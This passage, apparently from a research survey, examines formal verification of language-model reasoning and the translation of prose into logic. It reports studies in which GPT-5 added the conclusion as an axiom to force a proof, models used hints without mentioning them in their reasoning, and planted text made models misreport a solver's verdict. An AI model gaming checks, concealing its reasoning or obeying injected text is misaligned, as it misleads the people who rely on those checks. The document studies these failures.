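- If line 3 adds the numbers instead of subtracting them, the result is 38 days. The checker accepts this too, because addition and subtraction have the same type.

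### Typing school arithmetic

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, built a checker of this kind for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. GPT-5 wrote each solution as a small program that lists premises, operations and an answer. The types are numbers with simple units such as "count" and "usd". The checker requires identical units for addition and forbids division by dollars. It leaves out any operation that fails and joins the rest into a graph.

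One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 single fruit. The program calculates 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187, with "count" as the unit throughout, and passes the type check. But because clusters and fruit have the same unit, a program that added 6 clusters to 67 fruit would also pass.

A chain doesn't have to be flawless to be certified. Perrier uses two standards:

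- **Relaxed:** at least 30% of the steps meet the conditions of their rules, and a path of typed steps leads from the premises to the answer.
- **Strict:** at least 80% of the steps meet their conditions, at least 80% of the operations have valid units, the numbers are consistent, and there is a path to the answer.

In Lean, by contrast, a single bad step makes the whole proof fail.

In another example, the unit error comes from a mislabeled number. Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. The program labels the 60 as a count, so 500 − 60 fails the unit check. Only one of the two operations then has valid units, so the chain fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. The answer of $940 is correct. Perrier presents the subtraction as a flaw in the reasoning, but the 60 is given in dollars in the problem, so the label is the only mistake.

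The system generates three programs per question, discards the uncertified ones and returns the most common answer among the rest. If none is certified, it abstains. The table shows the results for 199 questions, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Answer only, no written steps | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a certified chain | not applicable | 140 (70.4%) | 112 (56.3%) |
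| Questions answered correctly | 39 (19.6%) | 139 (69.8%) | 108 (54.3%) |

Answering every question with a certified chain resulted in one false acceptance under the relaxed standard and four under the strict one. That is a good record, but it required abstaining on 30% to 44% of the questions.

The 50-point gain over the baseline is weaker evidence about the effect of types, because GPT-5 could not write any reasoning in the baseline. A fairer comparison would be an ordinary chain of thought without a type check. In *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the older model GPT-4o scored 95.0% on GSM8K this way.

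In one experiment, Perrier removed the certification step, and a vote among all the programs scored only 35.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that 762 of 1,200 individual runs (63.5%) were correct. Three runs for each of 199 questions would make 597, so the 1,200 runs evidently come from a different or larger experiment. In that set, 91.6% of the runs that met the strict standard were correct, compared with 42.4% of those that did not. Certification was therefore a useful sign of a correct answer, but its absence was weak evidence of an error.

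### Proving each step in Lean

A short list of arithmetic rules can't cover a proof about divisibility or inequalities. Liu and colleagues let Lean judge the steps instead. Their system, Safe, works in three stages:

1. A language model splits a finished solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem for each step that would justify it if proved, or decides that the step needs no check.
3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem, and Lean checks each attempt.

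In one problem, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution states that the original price was $36. The theorem for this step is:

salePrice = 14.40, salePrice = 0.4 × originalPrice ⊢ originalPrice = 36

The proof confirms the division. The second premise is GPT-4o's reading of "60% off", which the proof takes for granted.

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 had written for 500 competition problems.

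| Outcome | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized and proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |
| Formalized, but no proof found | 5,792 | 13.3% |
| No check needed, or formalization failed | 12,843 | 29.4% |

Safe records the two outcomes in the bottom row separately, so each step ends in one of four states.

A step without a proof may still be correct. GPT-4o may have turned a correct step into a false theorem, or the prover may have run out of attempts before proving a true one. Of the steps without a proof, 40.4% belonged to solutions with the right final answer, compared with 56.7% of the proved steps. The figure for proved steps is low partly because a solution can contain many valid steps and still have an error in another.

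A refutation, which is a proof that the theorem is false, would be stronger evidence of an error. Cornish and colleagues have a prover attempt both the theorem and its negation. The faulty step "a > b, b > c ⊢ c > a" can be refuted with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1, which make both premises true and the conclusion false. If the prover can prove neither the theorem nor its negation, the question stays open. Safe has no separate state for a refuted step, so it treats a false theorem the same as a difficult one.

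Because individual states are unreliable, Safe doesn't reject a solution for one missing proof. Instead, a very small neural network computes a score between 0 and 1 from the sequence of states, without the text of the steps. Safe combines this score with that of a process reward model, a language model trained to estimate whether a series of steps will lead to a correct answer, and uses the result to choose the best of five solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

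| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Best reward model | Best pair of reward models | States only | Safe | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 34.7 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |

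The states clearly contain information, since a network given only the states chose better solutions than chance would. But Safe's advantage over a pair of ordinary reward models was between 0.4 and 2.3 points, and Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model. Safe also doesn't guarantee the solution it chooses, because the highest-scoring one may contain unproved steps.

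A proved step can still be wrong, because Cornish and colleagues found that programs that translate steps into Lean often turn a wrong step into a provable theorem. *HERMES* (2025), a later system, translates each theorem back into prose and has a language model compare the result with the original step before trying to prove the theorem.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an attempt to train a reasoning model to write the Lean proof itself. The model's proofs passed in 13.77% of cases on one set of logic problems and in 4.35% on another. Those that passed usually consisted of a single powerful command and bore little resemblance to the written reasoning. Such a proof can establish the conclusion without checking the written steps.

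### Arguments about tax and medicine

Outside mathematics, chains of thought rely on documents and common knowledge. *FoVer*, published in TACL in 2025, uses first-order logic and a solver to check reasoning written in natural language. *VeriCoT*, by Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at AWS, does the same and also looks for the premises that a chain leaves out.

VeriCoT keeps a list of the formulas it has accepted so far. A language model translates each new step into logic, and an SMT solver compares the result with the list.

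- If the translation fails, the step is *untranslatable*.
- If the list entails the opposite of the step, the step is a *contradiction*.
- If the list entails the step, VeriCoT accepts it.
- Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. If the step follows once these are added, VeriCoT accepts both. If not, the step is *ungrounded*.

VeriCoT keeps checking later steps after one fails, but the chain passes only if every step does. This requirement is much stricter than Perrier's standards or Safe's score.

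In the worked example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his father Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the chain is that he is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The document contains the rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, so Charlie qualifies.

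If the step claimed that Charlie was at most 15, VeriCoT would find it ungrounded under Feng and colleagues' formulas, although they say it would report a contradiction. The supplied premise is only that he is at most 18, so the step is consistent with the premise but not entailed by it. A contradiction would need a further premise that sets a minimum age, such as that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. The chain fails either way, but the stated reason matters to someone who wants to repair it.

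The table shows results for reasoning chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. ProofWriter contains artificial logic puzzles, SARA contains questions on tax law, and BioASQ contains questions on biomedical research. The recall figures are calculated from the published figures.

| Percentage of | ProofWriter | SARA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains with a correct answer | 75.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
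| Chains that passed | 45.2 | 15.2 | 25.3 |
| Passed chains with a correct answer (precision) | 94.1 | 87.0 | 84.3 |
| Correct chains that passed (recall) | 56 | 17 | 26 |
| Chains that passed without supplied premises | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

The bottom row shows that chains of thought are rarely complete as written. Even on the logic puzzles, almost none could pass the check until a language model had filled in the gaps.

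Letting a model fill in missing premises also weakens the check, because the model may support a step with a false premise. The solver only checks that the premise is consistent with the list. Feng and colleagues give "the sky is purple" as an example of a premise that could pass, and they add a language-model judge to catch such cases. The judge accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises on SARA and 93.0% on BioASQ.

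On the logic puzzles, the share of correct answers was 18 points higher among chains that passed the check. On the biomedical questions it was only 3 points higher, and three quarters of the chains with correct answers failed the check. For a reader of a biomedical chain, the verdict is less useful than the list of supplied premises, which the reader can now see and challenge.

### Did the model reason this way?

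Perrier presents a certified chain as evidence of "computational faithfulness", meaning that the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. The checks described here can't establish that, because they examine only the text. Two models could arrive at an answer in entirely different ways, write the same text, and get the same result from the checker. Perrier concedes that the written steps need not have caused the model's answer. In 19% of the runs, even the agreement between the typed program and the model's own chain of thought was below 50%.

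Experiments give reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their chains of thought. Some models also kept writing steps long after they had settled on an answer. Other researchers found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem.

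*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests this by removing one step from a chain and seeing whether the answer changes. Most of the 16 models often gave the same answer without the step. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks, but in only 24% on medical questions. An unchanged answer is indirect evidence, because a model might work out the missing step again. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the facts the chain named as decisive and compares the new answer with the one the chain implies. Both tests require running the model again, whereas a proof checker needs only the finished text.

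A valid written argument is useful even if the model reached its answer another way, because the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Mathematicians publish proofs that differ from the way they found them, and other mathematicians can rely on the results. If a model takes a wrong answer from a hint and then writes a justification for it, the justification must contain a faulty step or a false premise. A reader who has a sound check of the steps only needs to examine the premises.

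How the model reached its answer matters more when someone wants to predict what it will do next. A valid chain would not reveal that the model follows hints, so it would not help anyone predict the answer to the next prompt that contains one. How the model reached its answer also matters when its premises depend on judgement. A model that compares two job applicants could start from "experience matters most" or "qualifications matter most" and write a valid argument for either person. If something else, such as an applicant's name, had already determined its choice, every step of the argument could still pass.

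## Does the formula mean what the sentence means?

Solvers and proof kernels work on formulas, but people write rules and answers in prose and read the results in prose. Every check on a written claim therefore depends on translations that the solver or kernel cannot verify. For example, when a model wrote EG-VAR's formal goal with the wrong column name, Lean accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

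### Three translations

A system that checks prose has to translate the rules into a specification, the answer into a formula, and the solver's result back into prose. For example, an employer's policy might let staff carry over unused leave, except during probation, and allow only an employee's own manager to approve leave.

| Translation | Original | Faulty translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
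| Rules into a specification | "Staff may carry over unused leave, except during probation." | every employee may carry over unused leave | the check tells someone on probation that they may carry over leave |
| Answer into a formula | "Every manager can approve your leave." | some manager can approve your leave | the check accepts a false answer |
| Result into prose | unsatisfiable | "The claim can't be satisfied, so it is false." | the user believes that a proved claim is false |

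The specification omits an exception, and the formula for the answer has "some" where the sentence has "every". In both cases the solver makes no logical error but accepts a false claim. The error in the bottom row is easy to make because the solver receives the negation of the claim, so "unsatisfiable" means that the premises entail the claim.

Models also swap quantifiers in practice, writing "some" for "every" or the reverse. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) found that models often translated the same premise differently from one run to the next. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

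### Do models bend a formula to get a proof?

When a model writes both the formula and the proof, a mistranslation could help it complete the proof, because a distorted formula may be easier to prove. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming, which they define as an unfaithful formalization that makes a proof succeed when it would have failed with a faithful formalization. The definition concerns only the outcome, so the model need not have intended it.

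One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025, on 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar set called Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has premises and a conclusion in English. The model invents its own predicates, writes the premises as Lean axioms, and tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. If it can prove neither, it should answer "uncertain". Lean does not stop the model from adding the conclusion itself as an axiom, which would make the proof one line long.

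Kim and colleagues looked for four kinds of unfaithfulness.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "some" for "every", a reversed "if … then", the wrong predicate |
| Fabrication | an axiom with no basis in the premises, or the conclusion as an axiom |
| Omission | a missing premise, or a rule without its condition |
| Contradiction | axioms that conflict and therefore prove everything |

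They ran every problem three times under each of four conditions:

- **Free:** the model chooses which answer to prove.
- **Directed:** the model must prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem runs once with "true" and once with "false".
- **Nudged:** as in the directed condition, but the prompt hints that a literal translation may not be enough and gives no example of reporting failure.
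- **Two-stage:** the model first writes the axioms and the theorem. A second call receives these with the original problem and must add a proof without changing them.

Three signals marked a case as suspicious: a definite answer that was wrong, proofs of both "true" and "false" for the same problem, and axioms that changed between the two stages. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged whether the formalization in each suspicious case was faithful.

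When the models wrote everything in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In the free condition, 94% to 98% of the definite answers were correct. When the prompt asked for a proof of a false answer, the models usually reported failure.

The judge classified 124 wrong answers from the three one-pass conditions and found the formalization faithful in 95 of them. This is surprising, because a valid proof from faithful axioms should give the right answer unless the problem is faulty or the model's stated answer differs from what it proved. Kim and colleagues did find faulty problems in FOLIO, seven with contradictory premises and one with a wrong reference answer. The judge may also have missed errors in other cases.

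Of the 29 unfaithful formalizations, 11 added common knowledge that the premises did not state, and only 2 added the conclusion. The hint seems to have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition were unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. After faulty problems were excluded, a model proved both "true" and "false" on only four FOLIO problems. These samples are too small to measure how often gaming happens.

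The two-stage condition produced much clearer evidence. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, although the prompt prohibited this. Of the 105 additions that the judge classified, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with additions took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that it added them after a proof failed. An ordinary program could prevent this by inserting only the proof into a file that the model can't otherwise change.

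DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice. Its errors occurred when it first translated the premises, where a comparison between stages cannot reveal them. One problem shows the difference between the models:

- Premise: in Tokyo, the US team took more medals than any other.
- Conclusion: the US team took more medals than any other at the most recent summer Olympics.

The proof needs a rule that links medals won at a place to medals won at an event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" despite having a valid proof. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning had already stated that this would make the theorem trivial. It answered "true", which matched the reference answer, and the judge did not detect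 the mistranslation.

The judge also missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms.

This limits what we can conclude from finding no gaming in one-pass answers. An unfaithful formula that leads to the right answer triggers neither of the signals that apply to those answers. Kim and colleagues examined a sample of correct answers, but used the same unreliable judge. Their results are better evidence that these models seldom force a wrong answer than that the models' formulas are usually faithful.

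### A valid proof of the wrong reading

Even a model with no tendency to bend formulas can misunderstand a sentence. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes conformance from fidelity, both of which a check would have to establish. Conformance means that the output satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, which a solver can decide. But no procedure can decide fidelity, which means that the reading matches what the requirement's author meant.

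A checking process gives false assurance if it certifies that an output meets a requirement when the output violates what the requirement's author meant. This can happen even when the proof contains no mistake. In Shashank's experiments, the intended meaning is defined by a reference version that the experimenter wrote and tested beforehand.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet translated the written requirements for four hardware designs into formal properties, and a prover tested correct and faulty circuits against those properties. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 were equivalent to the intended reading. When the prover relied on a single model's translation, it certified 56 of the 244 cases (23%) in which a faulty circuit violated a requirement.

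Shashank's own system, the Formal Context Protocol, certified none of the 244. Among other conditions, it requires two independently written translations to be equivalent in the context of the other requirements. Because of this caution, it also certified only 31 of 104 readings on the correct circuits and referred the rest to a person.

In another experiment, a store wanted a program for gift cards. A card may hold at most $500, a load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, and the program must reject a load that would take the card over the limit. Suppose someone loads $495.01 onto an empty card. The load alone fits, but the bonus would bring the balance to $500.01. Read literally, as intended, the rules conflict, because the program must accept the load and the bonus then takes the card over the limit.

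Two formalizers (separate runs of Claude Opus) and the three models that wrote the program all counted the bonus towards the limit and rejected the load. The Formal Context Protocol certified the resulting violation in all three programs. Further proofs covered every possible sequence of calls, but they used the same reading and so confirmed the same error.

This may not have been an error. Many shopkeepers would want the program to reject the load, and the reference reading was the experimenter's choice. A proof could not settle the matter, since only the person who wrote the request knows what they meant.

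### Why agreement is evidence and not proof

Several systems, including ARc with its redundant translations, treat agreement between translators as a sign that a formula is faithful. This can fail, as in the gift card example, where five separate model runs agreed on a reading that did not match the reference.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If a sentence has one meaning, two formulas that are not equivalent cannot both express it, so at least one is wrong. A solver can also supply a situation in which one formula is true and the other false, such as the load of $495.01, and the author can then say what should happen. In the hardware experiment, all 45 disagreements between the two formalizers revealed an error. When they agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice.

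Agreement between translators is weaker evidence that a formula is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two translators each mistranslate 10 sentences out of 100. If their errors are independent, on average they will both be wrong about one sentence and both be right about 81, so at most 1 in 82 of the formulas they agree on will be wrong. Now suppose each still makes 10 errors, but five are on ambiguous sentences that mislead both translators in the same way, and the rest are on sentences that only that translator gets wrong. They then agree on 90 sentences and are wrong about five of these, or 1 in 18.

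Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from similar text and read the same ambiguous sentence. Software engineers long ago had several teams write the same program independently and found that the versions failed together more often than expected by chance. In three tasks in Shashank's experiments, formalizers agreed on a reading other than the intended one, and each time another model had already flagged the phrase as ambiguous.

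This suggests deliberately asking for disagreement. Shashank added a formalizer told to use the reading of a flagged phrase that the others had not chosen. The comparison then exposed the gift card problem. Across ten programming tasks, the added step removed all three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. Shashank designed it after seeing the failure, so it still needs to be tested on new cases.

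### Translating there and back

A translator can also be checked against its own output. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use three separate calls to a language model:

1. translate a rule into a formula
2. translate the formula back into English
3. translate that English into a new formula

An SMT solver then searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. Otherwise, a language model judges which translation went wrong first. The system repairs that translation and redoes the later ones, up to three times.

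Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. (One wildlife rule produced no formula with GPT-5.2.)

| Rules and model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 150 | 128 of 150 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 92 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 of 77 | 66 of 77 |
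| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 51 of 76 | 60 of 76 |

The solver never compares anything with the original rule. Suppose the first call translates "Staff may carry over unused leave, except during probation" without the exception. The second call receives only the formula, so it writes "Staff may carry over unused leave". The third turns this into the same formula again, and the rule passes. If the second and third translations were perfect, every formula would pass, however badly it represented the rule. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses omissions of this kind.

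Agreement can still be indirect evidence, because a rule that is hard to translate in one step is probably hard in the others too. To test this, one author compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 formulas that had passed, 13 were faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had minor errors. The difference could easily be due to chance, and none of the formulas was seriously wrong, so the test couldn't show whether the check would catch a serious error.

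The result also shows that a failed round trip often doesn't mean the original formula is wrong. The fault may lie in the translation back into English or in the final formula. Some of the rules that the system could not repair had exceptions. The model had translated the exception back into English as a positive rule, so the final formula had the opposite meaning.

For the same reason, the increase in agreement after repair overstates how much the original formulas improved. In about three quarters of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, Claude blamed one of the later translations. Repairing a later translation can remove a false alarm, but it doesn't change the original formula.

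Amrollahi and colleagues separately compared the original rule with its English back-translation, using a small language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Before any repair, the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed the solver's check and 24% of those that failed. This comparison could reveal the lost exception because it uses the original rule, but its results are estimates, and such models often make mistakes on legal prose.

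### Formulas that err on the safe side

A formula need not match a sentence exactly to be useful. A check on an answer proves the answer true to the policy if three entailments hold:

- the policy, as its authors meant it, entails the formal rules
- the formal rules entail the formula for the answer
- the formula for the answer entails the answer as the reader understands it

The solver checks only whether the formal rules entail the formula. The two translations may be inexact as long as the policy implies the formal rules and the formula implies the answer. The rule "every employee may carry over unused leave" is too strong if the policy makes an exception for probation, and the formula "some manager can approve your leave" is too weak if the answer was "every manager can". Either error could make the check accept a wrong answer. An error in the opposite direction, such as omitting one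 of the policy's permissions, would only make it reject some correct answers.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) presents a method for finding formulas that err in a chosen direction, either too strong or too weak. A formula is sufficient if it entails the statement, and necessary if the statement entails it. In the paper's setting, a company can safely enforce a sufficient formula and rely on a necessary one.

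Their example is the security rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four formulas, which require every request to have:

- A: a certificate and a signed token
- B: a certificate and an approved network address
- C: a certificate
- D: valid credentials of any kind

A solver arranges the candidates by strength in an entailment graph. A and B each entail C, and C entails D.

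To find the weakest sufficient formula, the search starts with the strongest candidates and tries to move to weaker ones. At each step it asks another language model, which Acar and Goldweber call an oracle, about the difference between two neighbours. If A is sufficient, moving from A to C adds only the situations in which C is true and A is false, where every request has a certificate but some request lacks a token. In symbols,

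C = A ∨ (C ∧ ¬A)

so C is sufficient exactly when C ∧ ¬A also entails the rule. The oracle has to judge only those additional situations, which is a narrower question than whether C captures the whole sentence. A search in the other direction starts with the weakest candidates and looks for the strongest necessary formula.

In the published example, if the context requires at least two independent layers of security, the search finds that A and B are each sufficient and that C is necessary. Systems that use certificates with some other second layer satisfy C but neither A nor B. The author of the rule can now say whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any other would do.

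Acar and Goldweber prove in Lean that the resulting formulas are safe if the oracle never accepts a false step, even if all the candidates are poor. If the oracle wrongly rejects a step, the search stops too early and returns a formula that is less precise but still safe.

However, the condition on the oracle is demanding, and the published example seems to violate it. The oracle accepts that the rule entails C, which means that every request must have a certificate. But a signed token and an approved address would also provide two layers, without any certificate. Someone who relied on C would be assuming a guarantee that the rule doesn't give.

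In a test on 20 statements about the security of Amazon's cloud services, the method selected only formulas that experts judged safe. Choosing the most common candidate formula was unsafe in 25% of cases. Using the same oracle without the graph was also unsafe in 25%, and it rejected every candidate in another 30%. This suggests that the narrower questions help, but 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. On 152 further statements, a language model flagged suspicious selections, and manual inspection confirmed that three were unsafe. Nobody inspected the unflagged selections, so there may have been more.

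### Readings from a grammar

All of these methods rely at least partly on a language model to decide whether a formula is faithful. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) removes the language model from that decision. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, to derive the possible meanings of a sentence. It then converts these meanings into logic by fixed rules, so the same sentence always produces the same set of formulas.

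This approach allows for ambiguity. "Every student read a book" has two readings:

- for every student, there is a book that the student read
- there is a book that every student read

The second reading entails the first, but the first can be true without the second if the students read different books. The system would accept a translation equivalent to either reading. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of translated sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Comparing each translation with a single reference formula would therefore reject many good ones.

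An SMT solver compares the language model's formula with each derived reading, and the system returns one of four verdicts:

- **Certified:** the formula is equivalent to one of the readings.
- **Not derivable:** the system has searched all the readings it supports, and the formula matches none.
- **Abstain:** the search was incomplete, the sentence contains an unsupported construction, or the solver could not decide.
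- **Invalid candidate:** the formula is malformed.

The system abstained from judging some translations, and Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy on the rest. When it passed only certified formulas to a solver, every answer the solver gave to a logic problem was correct. Most of the sentences came from public sets of logic puzzles such as ProofWriter, whose wording is far more regular than that of a staff handbook.

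The system can also help a language model repair a rejected formula. Ordinary retries succeeded in 4.8% of cases, and feedback from the check raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model the closest reading from the grammar raised it to 62.6%, though in that case the grammar had already done most of the translation.

A certified formula expresses a possible reading of the sentence, provided the grammar and the conversion rules are correct, but it may not be the reading the writer intended. If a teacher means that all the students read the same book, but the certified formula requires only that each student read some book, a check could accept the statement when each student had read a different one.

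The system's logic is also too simple for many factual claims. It has no functions or equality sign, so it cannot express left = 25 − taken. And grammatical analysis cannot determine which days "left" includes in that example.

### From the verdict back to prose

A correct translation into logic can still produce a false answer if the system misreports the solver's verdict. Huang and Deng (2026) studied this reporting step by itself in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave small formulas of yes-or-no variables, each with its correct verdict, to five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters and asked the models to report the conclusion.

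In ordinary conditions, the models almost always reported the solver's verdict correctly. Only Llama 3.1 8B ever reversed a verdict, in 4 of 240 cases. But when someone had planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside it, all five models sometimes reported the opposite of what the solver had found. A prompt that warned them about such text reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them. Huang and Deng did not test the largest commercial models.

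Some of the wrong answers repeated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a program that only checked whether the answer contained the right verdict would miss them. To catch every reversal, a program has to compare the answer's conclusion with the one that follows from the verdict. But a program that can work out the right conclusion can also give it to the user without a language model. Huang and Deng prove that this removes the problem, assuming that the formula is faithful and the solver is correct.

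This remedy suits yes-or-no questions. A useful reply often has to explain more, such as how the visitor with $35.40 could afford the park by buying credits. A fixed template can report the solver's numbers, but if a language model writes the explanation around them, its sentences are new, unchecked claims.

### Is a sound verifier enough for certification?

A position paper from August 2026 holds that a sound verifier is enough for certification when a language model translates sentences into formulas. This is correct if the certificate covers only the formula, since a sound verifier rejects every invalid proof.

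Kim and colleagues had already objected in April that a valid proof does not show that the translation is faithful. They raised this problem for proposals to have AI systems come with proof certificates that others can audit. If a model also writes the formal specification, the certificate can be valid even though the specification does not match what people wanted.

The evidence supports their objection when the certificate is supposed to cover the original sentence. In the hardware experiment, the proofs were sound, yet the prover certified 23% of the violations when it relied on one model's translation. Huang and Deng's proof that a verified system gives correct answers also assumes that the formula is faithful to the sentence.

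A person can close part of this gap by reading and approving the formal rules, as someone did with the Ryanair policy. That is practical for a policy because the system reuses the same rules for every question. But each new answer needs a new formula at run time, and if the system replies immediately, nobody reads that formula before the user reads the answer.

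## Which false claims pass a correct check?

A correct check can still pass a false claim. It compares the claim with rules and data, and these can be wrong or allow more than one answer. An answer can also contain statements that the rules do not cover. The examples in this section assume that every checker works correctly and that every translation is faithful to the part of the answer it covers.

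### What entailment guarantees

An entailed claim is true in every situation where all the rules and premises are true. So if an entailed claim is false, at least one rule or premise must be false too.

Even if the rules and data are perfect, a claim consistent with them can be false, because it only has to be true in one situation they allow, which may not be the actual one. The phrase "consistent with our policy" obscures this because it sounds like approval. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the documentation for ARc, describes the solver as checking whether a translation "is consistent with your policy rules", but the verdict Valid requires entailment. A claim that is only consistent gets the verdict Satisfiable.

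### Eight staff records

Suppose a language model fills in a staff record with three yes-or-no fields. The company has two rules, both true: managers work full-time, and remote staff are not managers.

| Manager | Full-time | Remote | Does the record obey the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no, a manager is remote |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no, it breaks both rules |
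| yes | no | no | no, a manager is part-time |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | yes |

Five of the eight records satisfy the rules, and one of these five is the employee's true record. A consistency check therefore accepts four of the seven wrong records.

Small mistakes pass the check more often than large ones. The model could get any one of three fields wrong in each of the five permitted records, which makes 15 possible single-field mistakes. Ten of these pass because they produce another permitted record. If the employee is a full-time office worker who isn't a manager, all three possible single-field mistakes pass.

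A longer record can be wrong in more ways and still pass the check. For example, a record might have 20 yes-or-no fields and 10 rules of the form "if A, then B", each connecting a separate pair of fields. Each rule permits three of the four combinations for its pair, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of the roughly one million possible records obey all the rules. Only one record is correct, so the rules exclude 94% of the possible records but still permit 59,048 wrong ones.

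An entailment check needs facts to start from. If a trusted tool finds in the staff register that the employee is a manager, the rules entail that she works full-time and isn't remote, so only one record is possible. If the tool finds that she isn't a manager, the rules entail nothing about the other two fields, so four records are possible.

For some facts, such as a person's birthday, no general rule could narrow down the possible answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the day and month only if it knew them. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A type that permits only real dates would accept all three answers, along with every other wrong day of the year. Only a record of his birthday could exclude them.

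### False sources and false rules

A false claim can pass even the strictest check if the record is wrong. If the database in the leave example shows 16 days taken instead of 13, the false answer "9 days left" passes every check, from the whole-number type to a proof based on the attested record. A check that uses the database also rejects the correct answer, "12 days".

The record may also have gone out of date since the tool read it. One precaution is to make a narrower claim, such as "On 1 September the register showed 9 days left", which is true even if the clerk made a mistake or the employee has since taken a week off. But the employee wants to know how many days she can take, and the narrower claim tells her that only if the register is right.

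*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes factuality, meaning correctness in absolute terms, from faithfulness to the input. "Faithfulness" here has a different sense from that in "faithful formalization". The claim "9 days left" is faithful to the database but factually wrong. A proof that starts from a source establishes only faithfulness to that source. In EG-VAR, for example, the table and the lifts also have to be right for the answer to be true. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks the actions of AI agents with a procedure proved correct in Lean, describes its guarantees as "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs".

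A second source can expose the error if someone compiled it independently. The employee's calendar might show 13 days of absence. A payroll system that copies its figures from the database would show 16 again, so the match would not be evidence that 16 is correct.

The premises can also come from the user. In an example from AWS, a policy makes full-time staff eligible for parental leave after more than 12 months. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, the chatbot replies that she is eligible, and the check returns Valid. It would still return Valid if she had misremembered and had been there for only 8 months. A system that required an attested fact for each premise would look up her starting date and detect the error.

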